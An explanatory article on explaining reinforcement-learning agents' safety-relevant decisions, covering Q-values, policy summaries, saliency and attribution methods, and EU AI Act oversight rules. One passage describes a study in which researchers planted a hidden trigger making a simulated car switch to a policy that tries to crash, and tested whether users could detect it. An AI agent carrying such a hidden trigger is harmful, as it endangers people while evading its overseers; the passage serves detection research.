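# Explaining the safety-relevant decisions of reinforcement-learning agents

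## What an explanation of an agent's decision has to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The agents covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) include players of Atari games and controllers for traffic lights, for heating and ventilation, and for emergencies in power systems. In many of these agents a neural network selects the action, and a person who inspects the network sees only numbers, which don't explain why it selected that action.

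Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the field that builds and tests explanations of reinforcement-learning agents. Many of its tools come from earlier work on classifiers, programs that label an input, for example by naming the animal in a photograph. Unlike a classifier's label, an agent's action affects what it encounters next, which is much of why its decisions are hard to explain.

### Reward, policy and value

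Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, a set of features such as a car's speed and its distance to the nearest object ahead. The agent takes an action a. The environment then returns a reward r = R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). In many tasks the agent receives only an observation, which is a partial view of the state. For example, a car's observation omits a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, even though the pedestrian is part of the state.

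The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. A policy can be deterministic, π(s) = a, or it can give each action a probability, π(a | s). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each one discounted by how far off it lies:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that arrives three steps from now lowers the return by 7.29, but with γ = 0.5 it lowers the return by only 1.25. An agent can therefore do something dangerous simply because the harm comes late and its designers chose a low discount factor.

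Two averages over possible futures follow from the return. The state value is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows its policy, and the action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

An agent with good estimates of its action values can act by taking whichever action has the highest one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, builds the estimates from experience. After each step it applies the update

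Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

This procedure does not store reasons for the agent's decisions. Each update changes some numbers slightly, without recording which experience caused the change. When a neural network replaces the table of values, as in the deep Q-network (DQN), one update also changes the estimates for many other states. People wrote the reward function, but it only defines what counts as good or bad. The agent learns during training which situations call for braking, and what it learns is spread across the network's weights.

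Agents also differ in what they compute. A DQN computes a value for every action and picks the action with the highest value. A3C, another common algorithm, trains both a policy and a state-value function, but only the policy chooses the action. Someone who explains an A3C agent's braking by the value of each action may be describing a quantity that the policy never used.

### Which decisions bear on safety

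A safety-relevant decision is a choice in a situation where at least one available action carries a materially higher risk of harm than another. The definition depends on the available actions, not on the outcome. A car that brakes in time for a pedestrian has made a safety-relevant decision even though no one was hurt, and so has a dosing agent that withholds a drug from a patient who turns out not to need it. If a car has left braking so late that every action ends in the same collision, it no longer faces a safety-relevant decision. The decision that mattered came some steps earlier, and even an accurate explanation of the last step would miss it.

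Many actions are dangerous only because of what follows them. When a software agent deletes a file, the harm comes later, when another step needs the file and no copy exists. Holding speed with a pedestrian 40 m ahead is ordinary driving because the car can still brake, but at 6 m the same action may be lethal. Action values include what happens afterwards under the agent's own policy, but only to the extent that the reward function counts it. If the designers had forgotten to penalise collisions, the action values would not reflect the danger to the pedestrian. An explanation of a dangerous action therefore sometimes has to identify something missing, either a penalty left out of the reward function or an obstacle that the agent's sensors did not detect.

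### A car and a pedestrian

Suppose a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian 6 m ahead, and its agent can brake, keep its speed or swerve. The designers defined the reward as the sum of terms for progress along the route, collisions and passenger comfort, so the value of each action splits into the same three parts.

| Action | Progress | Collision | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
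| Keep speed | 8 | −12 | 0 | −4 |
| Swerve | 6 | −6 | −2 | −2 |

The policy brakes whenever the pedestrian is less than 9 m away, so the car brakes here. Braking also has the highest total. On progress and comfort alone, keeping speed would rank first with 8 points, followed by swerving with 4 and braking with 2, but adding the collision column reverses that order.

Each entry is an expected value, averaged over possible futures. The −12 for keeping speed includes futures in which the pedestrian steps back unhurt, and it is calculated as if the agent returns to its policy at the next step, and so brakes. The value of braking is −1 because some risk of a collision remains even if the agent brakes now.

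### What people ask, and who asks it

A passenger who asks why the car braked may mean one of several questions. One is how the car behaves in general, and the answer is that it brakes for pedestrians closer than 9 m. Another is why it braked at that moment. This can be answered by what the agent observed, which was a pedestrian 6 m ahead, or by what it expected, which was that braking would have the highest return. Both answers are true.

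The passenger may also ask why the car braked rather than swerved. In contrastive explanation, braking is the fact and swerving is the foil, and the answer consists of the differences between them. Swerving would have scored 3 points higher than braking on progress, 5 lower on collisions and 1 lower on comfort. If the passenger asks what would have changed the decision, the answer is that the pedestrian would have had to be at least 9 m away. If the passenger asks where the car learned this, someone has to find the training episodes that lowered the value of driving on towards people.

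In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) divide the field along similar lines. They distinguish explanations of the immediate context of one action, explanations that refer to training or to parts of the decision problem, such as the reward, and explanations of long-term behaviour. They also urge researchers to state which questions a method can answer, because a user may mistake a correlation reported in an explanation for a cause. One method they discuss records the experiences that most influenced individual decisions, but they note that it remains unclear how a developer should change the training to remove a bad habit.

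What an explanation must cover depends as much on who is asking as on how the question is worded. Developers have the network, the training data and a simulator, and they can rerun the same crossing many times with one detail changed. Much of the field's software is for them. Four of the five visual toolkits that Saulières describes are for experts who debug agents. An operator, such as a safety driver or an engineer in a grid control room, has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether to override the agent. Accident investigators have time, but they have only one event to study and depend on whatever the car logged. They need to know which of the decisions before the collision made a difference and whether the same fault will recur. The pedestrian has access to none of this and must rely on an explanation from someone else, often a party with an interest in how it sounds.

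One explanation will rarely suit all of these people. Milani and colleagues list two properties that depend on the audience: relevancy, which is whether an explanation gives a particular group any insight, and cognitive load, which is the mental effort needed to use it. Both properties are hard to measure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European Union law entitles operators and affected people to some of these answers. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets special requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability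 to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

The Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under the Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

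Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. It is therefore unclear what practical effect the right has before December 2027.

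None of the three articles names a method of explanation or a test for one. Article 86 also fits a self-driving car poorly, because it concerns decisions that a deployer makes based on a system's output, as a lender does with a credit score, whereas the car's agent acts with nobody in between. The article covers only Annex III systems, and the law firm Steptoe notes that it excludes safety components used in managing road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. In 2026, machinery moved into a part of Annex I whose products fall mostly under their own sectoral laws. If a company builds an agent on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office may order the company to explain its system.

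### Faithful, accurate, convincing

An explanation can correctly describe what an agent does but give the wrong reason for it. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. Fidelity is how often an explanation agrees with what the agent does. Researchers mostly compute it for surrogates, which are simpler models, such as decision trees, that imitate the agent so that people can read them instead. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

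Researchers define fidelity differently. Milani and colleagues tie it to the model's prediction, but a 2019 overview of evaluation methods, cited by Saulières, uses it to mean a match with the model's decision-making process, which is the same as faithfulness. Anyone who sees a high fidelity score has to check which of the two the researchers measured.

Imagine a second car, trained only on streets where every pedestrian stood on a painted crossing. Its network has learned to respond to the white stripes instead of the person. An engineer explains that the car brakes when a pedestrian is less than 9 m away. This explanation correctly predicts the car's action in all 1,000 test situations from the same streets, so its fidelity is perfect, and most people would find it convincing. But it is not faithful, because the car is responding to the stripes. On a street without stripes, the car would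 drive on towards a pedestrian 6 m ahead, although the explanation predicts that it would brake.

The faithful explanation is that the car brakes when white stripes fill the lower part of the image. Many passengers would find this absurd, and anyone who picked the more sensible-sounding of the two explanations would pick the wrong one. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. "The car always puts people first" sounds good, but it predicts the wrong action for every pedestrian on an unmarked street. A bare list of the car's actions in the 1,000 test situations matches its behavior in every one but explains none of it.

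Because fidelity is an average, it can hide a surrogate's errors in dangerous moments, which are rare. Suppose a car brakes for pedestrians in 100 of 10,000 recorded steps and keeps its speed in all the others. A surrogate that always keeps its speed agrees with the car 99% of the time but is wrong in every step where the car brakes for a pedestrian. Milani and colleagues point out that a surrogate may also fail in new states, because it learns only from those in the agent's example runs. They add that people are still reading an approximation rather than the original policy.

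It is easy to produce plausible explanations that have no connection to how an agent decides. In 2018 Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues collected people's explanations for pairs of states and actions, then trained a model on them to write explanations for an agent. Its explanations reflect how a person would account for the action. Milani and colleagues caution that such rationalisations can increase trust in an agent, and that this trust is "unfounded" when nothing connects the explanation to how the agent decides. An overseer of the kind described in Article 14 may be worse off with a fluent but wrong explanation than with none, because it gives them a reason not to press the stop button.

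How much faithfulness a person needs depends on the task. A high-fidelity rule is enough for an operator who only wants to predict the car's next move, as long as the streets resemble those where engineers tested the rule. An investigator, or a developer about to release the car in a new city, needs to know about the stripes. To discover their role, somebody has to intervene, for instance by painting over the crossing and watching whether the car still brakes.

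### What researchers have chosen to explain

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what each method explains and how. The survey separates explanations of the whole policy, of a particular sequence of steps, and of a single action.

| Target | Works | Ways of explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 176 | Readable policies (88), readable descriptions of the decision problem (49), summaries (29), visual analysis (10) |
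| Single action | 90 | Mainly the importance of features of the state (54) and expected outcomes (31) |
| Sequence | 13 | Counterfactual sequences (6), important elements (4), readable descriptions of the decision problem (3) |

The counts add up to 279 because some papers fall under more than one target. Rietz and colleagues (2023), for example, combine a policy in readable layers with an account of the rewards behind each action. Only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within XRL include a user study.

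Saulières counts more explanations of policies than of single actions, but that lead depends partly on which works are included and how they are classified. About 30 of the 176 policy works did not have explanation as their main aim; Saulières includes them because their form happens to be readable. A small decision tree that controls a car describes the whole policy, but a person can also follow one branch to see why the car braked. Milani and colleagues therefore classify readable policies as explanations of single actions. If Saulières had done the same with all 88 readable policies, the totals would be 88 for policies and 178 for actions.

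The count for sequences is 13 either way. Saulières attributes this to the influence of research on classifiers, which have a model and individual predictions to explain but nothing that corresponds to a chain of decisions. The number understates how much attention researchers pay to consequences, since the 31 works on expected outcomes all describe where a decision might lead. But an accident investigator starts from a known bad ending and has to explain it from the long run of decisions before it. Only the four works on important elements address that problem directly. One of them, the EDGE algorithm of W. Guo and colleagues (2021), learns to predict the final reward of an episode and marks the time steps that contributed most to it. Saulières reproduces an illustration of the algorithm applied to a lost game of Pong.

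## Policy summaries: choosing which behaviour to show

A policy summary presents a few situations selected for what they reveal about the agent. Selection is needed because a car can drive for thousands of hours in a simulator, more than anyone has time to watch, and a random sample can easily miss safety-relevant decisions, which are rare. If the car brakes for pedestrians in 100 of 10,000 recorded steps, a person who watches 50 steps picked at random has a 60% chance of seeing no braking.

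*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) formally defines a policy summary as a set of k clips, T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩, where each clip consists of l consecutive states and the action the agent took in each. People can watch only a few clips, so k has to be small and the choice of clips matters a lot. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) cites experiments in which people's interpretation of a policy depended heavily on which examples they saw.

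### Clips of the most important states

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed the method that later studies often use as their baseline. It scores each state by its importance, which is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

At the crossing, braking is worth 1, swerving −2 and keeping speed −4, so the importance is 1 − (−4) = 5. Suppose that on an open road keeping speed is worth 9, braking 7 and swerving 6.5. The importance there is 9 − 6.5 = 2.5. The choice of action matters twice as much at the crossing, so the crossing is the better state to include in the summary.

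The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a list of the k most important states so far. At each step it computes I(s) for the current state and adds the state if the list has room. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if it scores higher. The algorithm saves the steps around each listed state as a clip, since a single frame would not show what the agent was doing. The clips left at the end of the run are the summary.

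A list like this can fill up with near-duplicates. Suppose it has two places, one taken by a crossing with importance 5 and the other by a motorway merge with importance 4. The car then reaches a second crossing, almost identical to the first, with importance 4.8. HIGHLIGHTS replaces the merge with the second crossing, so the viewer gets two nearly identical clips. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state on the list instead of the lowest-scoring one. The second crossing is less important than the first, so it is not added and the merge stays.

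Amir and Amir tested their summaries on the video game Pac-Man. Participants watched clips of three agents with different amounts of training and judged which played better, as Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) recount in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Participants judged more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with the baseline summaries. Amir and Amir report a further improvement with the diversity variant. Other researchers have since combined the clips with a breakdown of the expected reward behind each action.

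HIGHLIGHTS needs action values, which agents such as A3C do not compute. An engineer can estimate them by adding the reward for each action to the value of the next state, as *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does for Pac-Man. However, an A3C agent's policy never uses these estimates.

### Dangers that the agent's values do not reflect

The method's main weakness is that it measures importance with the agent's own estimates. On an unmarked street with a pedestrian 6 m ahead, the car that learned to respond to white stripes instead of people might value keeping speed at 6.0, braking at 5.8 and swerving at 5.7. The state's importance would be 0.3, far below the 2.5 of an empty road, so the summary would omit it. If the car's values reflected the danger as they do at the crossing, the importance would be 5.

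HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does not solve the problem, because the unmarked street's score of 0.3 is lower than that of the open road or the crossing, whichever the algorithm treats as most similar. Overestimated danger is much easier to catch. If the car assigned a disastrous value to driving over a plastic bag, the bag would score high, and the viewer would see the car brake hard for no good reason. HIGHLIGHTS is therefore better at exposing an agent that overestimates danger than one that underestimates it, although the second kind is more likely to kill someone.

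In the Pac-Man scenarios of *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, the high-scoring states were right next to food or fairly close to a ghost, where the stakes are obvious. Sequeira and Gervasio observe that selecting clips by large value gaps shows an agent's best performance, so they add other criteria to help viewers learn its limitations as well as its capabilities.

Summaries can also make good and bad agents look alike. Amitai and Amir point out in *I Don't Think So* (2021) that two agents probably share many of their important states, and if they act similarly there, their summaries will be similar even when one agent is much worse overall. They instead summarise the disagreements between two agents. For the two cars, the summary would show the unmarked street, where one brakes and the other drives on, even if nobody had suspected the stripes beforehand. But if both cars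 had learned to rely on stripes, they would agree, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

### Critical states, and noticing that one is missing

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that, for most tasks, a few critical states where taking a certain action is very important capture the essence of a policy. One way to measure a state's importance is to compare the value of the best action with the average over all actions, instead of with the worst. Suppose an agent has ten actions, nine worth 5 and one worth −5. The best action is worth 10 more than the worst but only 1 more than the average, because almost any action will be fine.

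By this measure the crossing scores 2.7, the open road 1.5 and the unmarked street 0.2, so the summary still omits the pedestrian on the unmarked street. But people can use this omission differently. If the engineers show every state that the agent treats as critical, not just the top few, viewers can compare the list with their own idea of what is dangerous. If they find no unmarked streets on it, they have a reason to keep the car off those streets or to take the wheel there.

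Huang and colleagues tested this reasoning with 72 participants in six conditions. One set of critical states, for the game Pong, left out those in which the paddle must move up at once to reach the ball. People who notice the omission should take over in similar situations and leave the agent alone elsewhere. Across their user studies, they found that seeing an agent's critical states helped people make better-informed decisions about whether to deploy it. The approach depends on viewers knowing the task well enough to notice which states are missing, which most people can do for Pong but would take a specialist for an agent that controls a power grid.

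### Clips from which a viewer can work out the rest

Another approach starts with the viewer. A good summary, on this view, is one from which a person can predict what the agent will do in situations they have not seen. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, turn this into an optimisation problem. They look for the k pairs of states and actions, T, that maximise

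ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

Here π* is the agent's policy, M is a model of how the viewer generalises from examples, π̂(T, M) is the policy such a viewer would infer from the summary T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

The best summary therefore depends on M, and Lage and colleagues compare two versions of it. In imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to do whatever it did in the most similar example. If the agent prescribes drugs, the viewer expects it to give a patient drug A because a patient with similar blood values got drug A. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer first infers what the agent is trying to achieve and then works out which action would achieve it. In the drug example, this viewer concludes that the agent is trying to lower a certain blood value and expects it to give whichever drug does that.

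In computer simulations, simulated viewers usually predicted an agent's actions much less accurately when the summary did not suit their way of reasoning. On the test questions for a simulated HIV treatment, a viewer predicted 67% to 78% of the agent's actions with a suitable summary, but 33% with an unsuitable one. In a gridworld, where an agent moves between coloured tiles worth different rewards, the figures were 78% to 100% with a suitable summary and 11% to 22% with an unsuitable one.

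Lage and colleagues then gave the same two tasks to 147 people. Each saw one summary and predicted nine further actions.

| Task | Summary for imitators | Summary for viewers who infer goals | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Gridworld | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation and only one described inferring goals, which is consistent with participants doing better with the imitators' summary. In the gridworld, the type of summary made no difference. How people reasoned seems to have mattered more there. Those who described inferring the agent's goal predicted 66% of its actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. But participants chose their own strategies, so those who inferred goals may have understood the task better.

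Even with the best of these summaries, people wrongly predicted the agent's HIV prescriptions more than half the time, so they would struggle to notice an unusual one.

### Graphs of one agent and of a team

A policy graph condenses all the recorded behaviour instead of selecting from it. Its nodes are groups of similar states, and its arrows show how often the agent moves from one group to another. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) aims to make such graphs easier for end users to understand.

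A graph can contain traces of a fault that clips would miss. Suppose one node stands for "pedestrian closer than 9 m", and the car that responds to stripes passed through it 1,000 times, 20 of them on unmarked streets. The graph would show braking in 98% of cases and driving on in 2%. A reader could not tell from the graph why the car drove on, because the node combines marked and unmarked streets. Separate nodes would make the cause obvious, so the choice of groups determines which faults the graph can reveal.

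Graphs also get large, especially for teams. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams in which each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Its baseline adapts CAPS by drawing one graph per agent, side by side. For nine agents with seven search-and-rescue tasks, this produced 534 nodes.

Their alternative is a Hasse diagram, which shows the order in which tasks must be done. An algorithm goes through each agent's completed tasks in order. It creates a node for every new task, adds the agent's name if the node already exists, and draws an arrow from the agent's previous task. It then deletes every arrow that a longer path makes redundant. If robot 1 clears rubble, robot 2 puts out a fire and both then carry a victim out, arrows lead from the rubble and the fire to the victim. There is no arrow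 between the rubble and the fire because either task can come first.

In the same search-and-rescue setting, the diagrams averaged 8 nodes, compared with 534 for the baseline. This comparison overstates the diagrams' advantage because each diagram covers one episode, while the baseline combines 100. Those 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, although many had a similar structure.

Twenty participants tried both methods and answered six questions with each, such as which robots were most likely to do a task. They got 4.25 right on average with the new method and 3.1 with the baseline, but rated the new method higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. They saw a table of which robots do which tasks, a list of ordering rules and the three most frequent plans, but not the diagrams. This is a sensible way to show a team's normal behaviour, but a dangerous plan that occurs once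 in 100 episodes is unlikely to be among the three shown.

Boggess and colleagues also generate answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what they do next. Each answer separates the conditions that must hold from those that may be needed, because the recorded order doesn't settle whether some of them are necessary. In a second study, 21 participants predicted the agents' behaviour better with these answers than with the baseline's for all three kinds of question, and rated them higher on all seven qualities. However, in a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 conditions that may be needed but none that must hold.

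### Summaries written by a language model

Viewers of clips and graphs have to work out for themselves what the agent is doing. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the SySLLM work, instead uses a large language model to write the interpretation. Its agents act in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft.

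A captioning program first turns each observation and action into text, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left and moves forward. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then writes a summary from a prompt containing a description of the task and the captions and rewards from 50 episodes in MiniGrid, or five in Crafter. If the record is too long for the model, it summarises the record in parts and then summarises those summaries. The system generates several candidate summaries, ten per agent in the 2025 version, and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It ranks the candidates by their distance from the average of these lists and picks the middle one, because those closest to the average tend to be too general and those furthest away too specific.

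To check the results, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 84% of the points the students made, with half credit for partial matches and a range of 69% to 93% across eight agents. The students accepted 84% of the model's points, with a range of 77% to 93%. All of them rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

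Admoni and colleagues call such hallucinations rare, but at 84% precision there are still a fair number of claims that experts would not fully endorse. More fundamentally, the experts judged the summaries by watching the agent, so their scores cannot show whether a summary gives the right reason for the agent's behaviour. The summary with the highest precision, 93%, described a Crafter agent that picks every action at random. The insights that Admoni and colleagues list from this summary include that the agent's behaviour is predictable and that it fails to learn from its failures. An expert watching the video could reasonably agree that the agent plays badly, but none of the listed insights mentions that it has no strategy.

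The captions also limit what the language model can explain. If the car's captions described pedestrians but not road markings, the model would have no information about the stripes and would probably write that the car brakes for people. A more capable model given the same captions would lack the same information.

In a user study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Participants also had to pick which of three short videos showed the summarised agent. The text and video groups both did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. For one of the three agents, which could see only the nine squares around it, people with the written summary were more confident in their answers. One participant, who had noticed the agent turning at random corners, remarked, "The summary explains why."

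### Letting the viewer ask

Every summary so far gives the viewer what somebody else considered informative. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let viewers request clips themselves. In their highway simulation, a user picks a starting situation, an end situation and a constraint from drop-down menus, for instance that the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and is behind a car the whole way. The software translates this into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events:

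lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

X means "from the next step" and U means "until". An algorithm then takes about a fifth of a second to search a library of recorded drives for stretches that satisfy the formula.

People without training in logic could use the menus. After about ten minutes of instruction, 38 participants answered six multiple-choice questions that asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions. Around 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. Most errors came from ignoring the constraint or confusing "behind" with "in front of".

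In the more demanding test, participants had to find a planted fault. Amitai and colleagues built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, when a second policy took over and tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two videos of the fault, proposed possible triggers, and then investigated, eight using ASQ-IT and five browsing 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips ordered by importance.

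Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. Initially, four HIGHLIGHTS users had listed the right trigger among their hypotheses, compared with two ASQ-IT users. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, which gave 2 points for listing the trigger among several hypotheses but required a single final answer. The results are only suggestive, because the study had 13 participants and one of the researchers interviewed each of them individually.

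ASQ-IT users could test a hypothesis by requesting clips with and without the supposed trigger. HIGHLIGHTS users watched more videos, an average of 47 against 30, but could not choose them. One complained that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence", because they needed a case that could prove them wrong. Users also found that the clips tended to show the moments before a crash but not the event that caused it. A large gap between action values marks the point where a crash is close, which may be some steps after the decision that led to it.

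Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overall impression, then using queries. The fault they planted suited the tool because the menus included both "lane 2" and "above". Someone inspecting the car that responds to stripes could ask for clips with a pedestrian ahead. If the library included unmarked streets, the inspector would see the car brake in some clips and drive on in others. Testing the stripes directly would require a menu entry for road markings, which someone would have had to think of adding.

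## Explaining an action by what the agent observed

A policy summary can show that a car brakes at crossings, but a passenger may want to know what the car reacted to when it braked just now. Attribution methods address this by scoring each part of the agent's input by how much it affected the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image to which the output is most sensitive. For a short list of measurements, such as speed and distance, a table of scores is enough.

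### Gradients and blurred patches

The simplest maps use gradients. The gradient of an output f with respect to a pixel xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Gradients are quick to compute, and researchers still use them. For example, *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) takes gradients of the value estimate and the policy's output, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and marks every pixel whose rescaled gradient is above 0.1.

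The drawback is that the small changes with the largest effect on a network are often patterns that never occur in real images, so the maps are hard to interpret. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead blur one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes. The blurred frame is

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

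Here Iₜ is the frame at time t, A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask M(i, j) is highest at pixel (i, j) and fades towards 0 around it, so the result is the original frame with one soft, blurry spot. The saliency of that spot is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, Φ(Iₜ, i, j))‖²

In this formula, π is the network's raw scores for the actions, before it converts them into probabilities. Repeating the calculation for every fifth pixel in each direction gives a map of the whole frame. Using the value estimate instead of the scores gives a second map, which can look quite different.

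Suppose the car's raw scores at the crossing are 4 for braking, 1 for keeping speed and 0 for swerving. Blurring the pedestrian changes them to 1, 3 and 0, so the pedestrian's saliency is ½(3² + 2² + 0²) = 6.5. Blurring a tree instead changes the original scores to 3.9, 1.1 and 0, so the tree's saliency is 0.01.

A map like this might show that the car responds to white stripes instead of people. Greydanus and colleagues ran a similar test on three Atari games. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hint pixels. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games.

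They also showed videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent to 31 students. Without maps, 35.5% correctly judged that the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 58.1% did with maps. All the students saw the plain videos first, so part of the improvement may come from a second viewing.

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that this was the only experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they had planted the answer themselves. An engineer inspecting the car has no planted answer to check the map against. If every pedestrian in the recordings stands on a crossing, a blurry spot over the pedestrian's feet also covers the stripes, and the engineer cannot tell from the map which of the two affected the car's decision.

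### Masking objects, and features specific to the action

Another option is to hide whole objects. In a method proposed by Iyer and colleagues in 2018, software finds each object on the screen and paints over it with the background colour. The object's saliency is the resulting drop in the value of the chosen action â:

S(f) = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

where s′ is the state without object f. The trouble is that some objects affect the value of every action. Suppose the car passes a sign showing that its destination is near, and that hiding the sign lowers the values of braking, keeping speed and swerving by 3 each. The sign gets a saliency of 3 for braking, although it gives the car no reason to prefer braking. This problem comes from action values themselves, which, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, note, combine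 how good the situation is with how good the action is.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to correct for this. It has four steps:

1. Convert the action values into shares that add up to 1, P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), and compute how much the chosen action's share falls when the feature is hidden: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
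2. Leave out the chosen action, compute the shares of the remaining actions in the same way, and measure how much hiding the feature changes them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if nothing changes.
3. Convert D into a similarity score, K = 1 / (1 + D).
4. Combine the two: S(f) = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The destination sign now scores 0, because lowering all values by the same amount leaves every share unchanged. A feature that mostly changes the ranking of the other actions also scores low, because its K is small.

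That last correction can give hazards too low a score. At the crossing, braking is worth 1, swerving −2 and keeping speed −4. Suppose that hiding the pedestrian changes these to the open-road values of 7, 6.5 and 9. Braking's share falls from 0.95 to 0.11, so Δp is 0.84. But hiding the pedestrian also makes keeping speed better than swerving, which lowers K to 0.37 and the pedestrian's final score to 0.51. The pedestrian is a reason to brake because it makes the alternatives worse, but SARFA lowers its score because it makes them worse by different amounts.

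Puri and colleagues tested SARFA's maps mainly on chess. Forty players solved 72% of puzzles with these maps, 57% with no map, 41% with blur-style maps and 25% with object-masking maps. In a separate test on 100 puzzles, SARFA's maps also best matched the pieces that three experts considered important. Both tests show that the maps help people find good chess moves, but not that the maps reflect how Stockfish, the program that produced the moves, found them. Stockfish relied on searching ahead with hand-built rules.

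The method also cannot show the importance of something absent, such as an empty lane beside the car, because it only removes things. And since it hides one feature at a time, it can miss features when either one alone is enough to cause the action. If a car brakes for either a red light or a pedestrian and both are present, hiding one of them doesn't change the action, so each gets a score near zero.

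### Shapley values

Shapley values solve the problem of features that back each other up by hiding them in every possible combination. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!) × (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and v(C) is the quantity to explain when only the features in C are known. We get the same result if we reveal the features one at a time, note how much v changes when feature i appears, and average this change over all possible orders. The contributions of all the features add up to the difference between v when every feature is known and v when none is.

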